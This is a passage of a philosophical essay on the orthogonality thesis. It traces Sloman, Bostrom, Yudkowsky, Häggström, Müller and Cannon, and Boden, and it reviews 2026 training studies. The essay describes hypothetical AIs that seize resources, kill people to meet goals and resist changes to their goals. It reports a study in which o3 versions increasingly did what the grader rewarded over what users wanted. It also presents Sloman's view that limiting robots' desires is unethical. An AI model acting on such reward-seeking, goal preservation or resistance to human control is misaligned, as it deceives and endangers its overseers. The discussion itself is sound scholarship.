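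The thesis also requires that goals and planning be separable at every level of intelligence, or that designers have some other way to impose a goal, such as Armstrong's gunman. It would fail if high intelligence required knowledge that gave every agent the same overriding motive. The version about AIs that people could build also needs a premise about training, because a design may be possible even if no available training method leads to it. Sloman's designs support only one of these premises, by giving detailed examples of agents of modest ability in which the source of motives is separate from the planner.

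### Dangerous goals

Bostrom also makes an argument about danger that is missing from the same three early texts. Even an AI that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi could be dangerous, because more computers would let it calculate more digits. It would often have a reason to acquire resources without limit and to eliminate anything that threatened its work, possibly including people. Bostrom's worry is that an agent could be extremely good at pursuing the wrong goal. The nursemaid in the nursery has good motives, and babies die because it has too much to do, so the problem there is how to manage its motives.

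Eleven years earlier, Yudkowsky had combined this kind of worry with the idea that goals are parts to design. The subtitle of *Creating Friendly AI* refers to "benevolent goal architectures", and he wrote that the future of humanity was at stake. His *supergoals*, which an agent values for themselves, are the same as top-level motives, and his *subgoals*, which it values for what they lead to, are the same as derived goals.

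Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with arithmetic. If doing *A* is worth 14.81 more than not doing it, and an event *E* has an 83 per cent chance of leading to *A*, then *E* is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If a change elsewhere reduces the advantage of *A* to 10.06, the value of *E* drops to 8.35. Subgoals therefore gain and lose value as the agent's predictions and other goals change. A supergoal's value does not come from its predicted results, so it has to come from somewhere else in the design.

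Yudkowsky gives the example of a traffic-control AI. If it reduces congestion because people want to arrive on time, its goal already includes a concern for people. If reducing congestion is instead a supergoal, an end in itself, the AI might start running over pedestrians to speed up the traffic. It would do so because it had never occurred to it that running people over is bad, not because it was a fanatic. Sloman had noted that a subgoal can become an end by accident, and in the traffic AI such a change could kill people.

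Yudkowsky also argued that human reactions do not come automatically with intelligence. In his example, a young AI that is punched on the nose may look for ways to avoid another punch, such as standing somewhere else. Hitting back is not an obvious solution, and people do it because evolution gave them the reflex. Pfeifer's program FEELER fits this argument, since it could acquire the goal of harming a careless taxi driver only because Pfeifer had written a rule for producing such goals.

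Yudkowsky proposed more than choosing the right supergoal. He separated the content of friendliness (which decisions are right) from the ability to learn it and from the structure that makes an AI want to learn it. He thought only the structural problem was unique to friendly AI, because the other two resemble the problems of acquiring and using any skill or belief. He also argued that a good architecture would help an AI recover from its programmers' mistakes. In Sloman's terms, building such an architecture is closer to designing motive generators than to writing a list of motives.

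The architectural researchers anticipated part of the orthogonality thesis, but this does not show that they influenced its later defenders. None of these three works by Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky lists Sloman in its references. That doesn't rule out influence, since ideas can spread through conversation or textbooks. A simpler explanation for the similarity is that Bostrom and Armstrong discuss Hume, as Sloman did, and that anyone who has written a program that accepts different goals could think of a shared planner independently. Sloman's 2009 article appeared eight years after *Creating Friendly AI* and only three years before Bostrom's paper. At least one of Sloman's ideas did reach a later writer on artificial minds. Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014) begins with Sloman's 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds".

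## Where the architectural picture limits that independence

### Motives that need a particular architecture

The three greenhouse robots could exchange motives because watering tomatoes, drying out peppers and straightening pots need only the beliefs and planner that the robots already share. Some motives need more than these. In *The Architectural Basis of Affective States and Processes* (2005), Sloman, Ron Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz held that a creature without the right architecture cannot have an obsessive ambition or feel proud of its family.

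A greenhouse robot would need a concept of itself, some idea of which other robots it belongs with, and standards for judging them to be proud of its family. A new motive generator could not supply all this. An obsessive ambition needs different machinery because it must keep producing motives for years, and these must take up attention even when the agent tries to think about something else. An agent with unlimited attention could have the same ambition but could hardly be obsessed, because the ambition would never displace other thoughts.

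Sloman complained in 1978 that a program that represents hunger as a single number leaves out most of what happens in people. In some communities, hungry people happily eat caterpillars or locusts, which hungry people elsewhere find unappetising, so even hunger depends partly on what people have learned from their culture.

The words "more or less" in the orthogonality thesis allow for exceptions, but not obviously for motives that a robot's architecture rules out. Bostrom mentioned goals that are too complicated for a system's memory. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) takes the phrase to exclude paradoxical goals, such as the goal of becoming less intelligent. Pride in one's family is not paradoxical, and extra memory would not give it to a robot that has no concept of itself. Two robots could be equally intelligent in Bostrom's sense even if only one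 were capable of pride.

The thesis still holds, because it concerns which agents are possible, and a highly intelligent agent that is proud of its family is possible if its design includes the necessary parts. The stronger claim that the greenhouse exchange might suggest is false, because a designer cannot always give an intelligent agent a new motive without changing anything else about it.

A defender could also separate what an agent wants from how it wants it. A plain planner could have the final goal that people respect a certain family, and could pursue it very effectively without any pride. Bostrom's argument about danger requires only goals of this kind. But the thesis then covers less of what people usually mean by motivation. Beaudoin, in *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, counts standards and attitudes as motivators alongside goals. Someone can like a melody, for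 instance, without having the goal of hearing it. He also argues that remembering a person does not make a robot attached to them, because an attachment would have to change the robot's motive generators, predictions and priorities. A designer might be able to copy all of that from another robot, but would then be copying a large part of a mind.

Architecture matters more for which motives are likely than for which are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts Bostrom's point that an artificial mind need not care about its reputation or its group, as members of a social species often do, but argues that this possibility doesn't show that hostile AI is likely. If developers mostly build agents with similar architectures, those agents may have a fairly narrow range of motives, however strange other possible agents are.

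### Final goals that do not last

An agent of the kind Sloman described may have no lasting final goal. In 1978 he wrote that some robots would need to develop their motives in the light of experience to cope wisely with changing situations, including changes in their relationships with people. He saw that they might then acquire aims their designers had not foreseen. If he was right, this sort of intelligence requires motives that can change.

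But a robot with a fixed final goal could deal with many changes by altering its derived goals. If its final goal is an old man's welfare, it might help him walk and later, when he can no longer leave his bed, read to him. Sloman's claim needs a case in which the robot acquires a new top-level motive. For example, it might feed the man's cat because he is fond of it, become attached to the cat, and go on feeding it after he dies. However, the robot could have looked after the man just as intelligently without acquiring that motive. Learning of this kind makes changes in top-level motives likely, but Sloman did not show that intelligence requires them.

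There is also an argument that intelligent agents will resist such changes. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains it with an AI whose final goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. Suppose that something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead. Its only criterion for comparing the two goals is its present goal, so it chooses whichever would lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always the goal it already has.

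Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maker and demands that it adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. Otherwise the kidnapper will smash the paperclip maker and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the paperclip maker agrees, the kidnapper will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal. Häggström notes that this blackmail works under the two classical theories of rational choice but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer theory whose supporters wanted, among other things, to protect agents from such threats.

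The argument for keeping one's goal is much less clear for an agent with several top-level motives. Suppose a household robot cares about its owner's health, the plants and tidiness, each for its own sake, and considers giving up tidiness. This would be better for the owner's health and the plants, because the robot would have more time for them, but much worse for tidiness. The robot will keep all three motives if a change must be better for all of them, but it will give up tidiness if a majority is enough. Predicting what it will do therefore requires knowing its motive comparator.

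Many motives also change without any decision. The woman who gradually becomes a supporter of her town's football club never compares the new motive with her old ones and approves the change. Häggström's argument applies only to changes of goal that an agent can foresee and prevent. She could have prevented this change by staying away from matches, but only if she had known that going to them would change her motives.

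The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maker could not see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never been to make as many paperclips as possible, but to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some more basic measure, and then to pursue that. Anyone can use this reasoning to claim that an agent's final goal never changed, just as anyone can redescribe Sloman's block-pushing robot as a seeker of rewards. The woman's final goal would have to be "support the club, if I come to live near it", with a clause for every other attachment she might have formed. Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes part of the theory he was defending, that stable final goals are possible.

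He also describes a more useful way to think about changing goals, which he takes from Armstrong. An agent's goals follow a path through the space of possible goals, and the question is where such paths end. Under the orthogonality thesis, most goals are possible end points. If every intelligent agent discovered and obeyed the same morality, there would be only one end point. There might also be a moderate number of end points, each attracting agents that start near it, or an agent's goals might never settle. In the last two cases, designers choose an agent's initial goals but only partly control how they change.

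### Reflecting on one's own goals

People sometimes change their goals by thinking about them, and Müller and Cannon use this fact against the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. That argument combines the premise that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control with the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think the conclusion does not follow, because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means *general* intelligence, the ability to do better than people in virtually every domain of interest, and in the second it means *instrumental* intelligence, skill at achieving whatever goals the agent already has.

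They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning throughout. If that meaning is general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up, and an agent that surpassed people in every domain should be able to do the same.

If intelligence is only instrumental, the loss of control becomes doubtful. Programs already play chess and Go far better than people without threatening anyone, because their calculations don't extend beyond the board. A dangerous Go program would have to think about its power supply, and perhaps about bribing or killing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could think about these things would not also consider that some things matter more than winning at Go.

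They use an army as a comparison. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. This illustrates the difference between planning and meta-management well, but it does not show anyone revising a final goal, because winning the battle was only a means to winning the war, which the general is still trying to do.

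Häggström, who thinks that all intelligence is instrumental, replies that being able to consider a thought differs from accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept a false statement, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. A superintelligent Go program could consider the statement that killing all humans has negative utility. But if "utility" means the number of games it wins, the statement is false whenever killing them doesn't change that number. If the statement means that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, the program could accept it and still not care.

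Häggström allows for one way out, which requires that an objectively correct morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and that discovering it would compel the agent to obey. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that they hold but gives the combination some probability, so he thinks this possibility reduces the danger from AI without removing it. Even if all three hold, people might not be safe. He cites a passage in which Bostrom imagines that the correct morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligent AI that obeyed it might turn human bodies into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

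Müller and Cannon are right that a general intelligence could examine its goals, and Häggström is right that it would need a standard to judge them by. The agents in his examples have only one goal, so they can judge it only by itself. An agent with several top-level motives can judge one of them by the others. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on a goal because it conflicts with another. Someone who counts sand and also loves a friend may notice that the counting has kept them away from the friend's sickbed for a month, and may stop counting. This does not require an objective morality. Another person with the same powers of reflection, who loved only sand and solitude, might conclude that they should end the friendship.

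If intelligence includes reflection, it will sometimes change an agent's goals. But how reflection changes them depends on the motives the agent already has, so reflection gives no reason to expect all intelligent agents to end up with the same goals.

### Needs and caring

Boden doubted that machines have anything at stake in their goals. In *Robot says*, an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Boden (2018) argued that nothing matters to an AI system because computers cannot have needs, cravings or desires. Her New York Times obituary, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), quotes her as writing that robots "certainly won't want to" take over society, since a computer's goals "are empty of feeling".

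The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won’t take over the world because of their lack of emotions* summarises the reasoning. Living things have to seek out what keeps them alive, and hormones and other mechanisms make them do so. A machine's goals come from people, and achieving them brings the machine no satisfaction. Harvey (2024) similarly argues that AI researchers have overwhelmingly built tools, which have no motives of their own, so if robots ever did take over, the people who used them might be entirely to blame.

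Boden's essay opens with John Marcher, a character in a Henry James novella who spends years being helpful and considerate to a woman called May Bartram and discovers too late that she never really mattered to him. Sloman defined a motive by its effects, both on processing inside the agent and on outward behaviour. Marcher behaved much as a man who cared would have behaved, but such a man would probably also find thoughts of May interrupting his work, and would drop other plans when she fell ill. If neither was true of Marcher, she did not matter to him by Sloman's definition either.

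A definition of this kind still has to exclude some things. In a discussion of Boden's lecture on the blog Conscious Entities, one reader compared a hungry person with a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger. Another objected that a rock rolling downhill also ends up in a particular state, and nobody thinks it wants to be there. A third suggested that to care about a goal, a system must be able to weigh it against its other goals, which in Sloman's terms requires a motive comparator. The digger wasp fails this test. It leaves its prey at the entrance of its nest while it inspects the inside. If an experimenter moves the prey a few inches in the meantime, the wasp drags it back and inspects the nest again, over and over, while its young go unfed.

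By this standard a machine could care about something, but whether it would feel anything is a separate question. Sloman distinguished having an emotion from feeling it, while Boden did not count goals without feeling as real goals. The Michael Dukakis Institute reports that the psychiatrist David Silbersweig disagreed, and thought non-human systems might one day have a meaningful kind of subjective experience but that nobody knew how to verify it.

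Whether machines can feel matters less to how dangerous they are than Boden supposed. Conscious Entities describes a hypothetical self-driving car built to avoid collisions that does so by forcing all the other cars off the road. The car's lack of feeling would not make the other drivers any safer. Boden may be right that no machine will want power the way a dictator does, but Bostrom's argument requires only that a machine select effective actions.

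Her point about where goals come from is more promising because it matches a distinction that Beaudoin considers fundamental. Many present AI systems can take a task from a user, divide it into subgoals and revise their plans. Beaudoin contrasts them with systems that generate their own top-level goals. He imagines a household robot that detects, while vacuuming, that its owner has collapsed. The robot forms a new motive, to get medical help, which interrupts the vacuuming and is not a subgoal of it.

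Whether this motive is top-level depends on the design. If the designers gave the robot a standing goal that its owner should be safe, calling an ambulance is a derived goal. If the robot has no such standing goal but has a motive generator that responds to a collapse, getting help is a top-level motive. Both robots would call the ambulance, but the one with the standing goal might also notice a loose rug and remove it before anyone tripped. The other would do nothing about the rug unless some other motive led it to.

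Boden could say that the goal is still a human one because people supplied the mechanism in both designs, but by the same reasoning a mother's wish to protect her child would belong to evolution and not to her. Boden would also have denied that the robot cared about its owner. Velcro City's *Cold equations in the care vacuum* quotes her warning that relying too much on computer carers would betray the dignity of the people they looked after, because no computer carer can really care. Her warning could be sound even if the robot has motives in Sloman's sense. A person who needs care may want company from someone who feels something for them, and getting an ambulance at the right time does not meet that need.

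### Goals that developers train

A designer can change a greenhouse robot's motives by replacing one part, but the developers of current AI models have no such part to replace. Training adjusts a huge number of settings together, and the same settings produce the model's knowledge, its skills and whatever motives it has. Users can type in a new task, which resembles giving a planner a new goal. But whether the model does the task as they intended, does something that only looks right, or refuses depends on its training.

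In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues, from the AI company OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, published a study of this problem, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of one reinforcement learning run that had included no safety training. They taught each version that the grader scoring its work would reward one thing, while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward.

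Reinforcement learning usually makes a model better at its tasks, so ability and aims probably changed together in this run. The result is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since a different method might produce an equally capable model with other aims. It fits less well with the idea that a designer who chooses a reward has also chosen a goal. OpenAI used the grader's scores to train the model to do good work, and the model became more inclined to do whatever the grader would reward. But the study covers only one run, and a model may act this way from habit or as a means to something else, so the study does not establish that satisfying the grader had become a final goal.

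*Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) has more encouraging results. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, experimented on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to almost nothing. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

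Practice on similar cases seems to have taught the model something like a reflex for a familiar kind of situation. Training Claude to advise others had a wider effect and changed how the model itself behaved, as if the training had altered something like a motive generator. This is only an analogy, because the results do not identify any such part inside the model. A greenhouse robot that dries out peppers could learn to give excellent advice on watering them and go on drying them out, because its advice would come from its beliefs and its motives from a separate generator. The difference suggests that knowledge and motives are harder to separate in a trained model than in Sloman's designs. It does not refute Hume's claim that beliefs alone move nobody, since the training altered the model's settings and did not just give it new facts.

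Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which is supposed to give a model the intended values, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Such a model might be scrupulous about a principle when asked about ethics but careless about it when writing code. Its final goal would then be hard to identify, even at a single moment.

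Lindsey's remark is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues. Some training carries over to new situations but much of it does not, and developers often have to run tests to find out which kind they have used. They can influence a model's goals but cannot yet install a particular goal and know that it is there. Bostrom allowed for this difficulty in his 2012 footnote.

### Sloman on the values of robots

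Sloman had moral doubts about controlling what robots want. In 1978 he argued that really helpful robot servants would need desires, attitudes and emotions, for example to feel urgency when something went wrong. He expected people to disregard those desires and either suppress the robots by force or limit their minds by design, so that neither their desires nor their intelligence could threaten human interests. He compared such limits to the treatment of the deltas, the stunted lower caste in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. He thought many people who would be horrified to see test-tube babies treated this way would not mind doing it to robots, and he asked whether it was too extreme to call that racialism.

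In 2002 Sloman wrote a note titled "Why Asimov's laws of robotics are unethical". In Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot must not harm people, must obey them unless this would cause such harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either duty. These laws impose the kind of limits that Sloman had objected to in 1978, because they place every human order above anything the robot wants for itself.

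The comparison with babies is inexact because a child would have developed normally without interference, whereas a robot has no motives until somebody builds or trains it. Its designers have to give it some motive generators, so they cannot stay neutral. Sloman's objection therefore works better against designs that give a robot strong desires and then prevent it from acting on them than against designs that give it a sincere concern for people. A robot that wanted to help would lose little under a rule against harming anyone. Sloman's comparison suggests that he would also have been uneasy about creating a being that wants to serve, since the deltas are content with their work.

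Sloman's fear for the robots also has to be weighed against the danger they pose to people. If their motives develop in ways that nobody foresaw, as he expected, some may come to want things that are very bad for humans. Sloman recognised this possibility but treated it half as a joke, writing that perhaps the robots would be generous and let people live in reserves where they could harm only one another. His one hope was that humans would be lucky enough to produce machines wise enough to cure them of the insecurities that make them racialists. He was counting on luck, so he evidently did not believe that intelligent machines were bound to have good motives.
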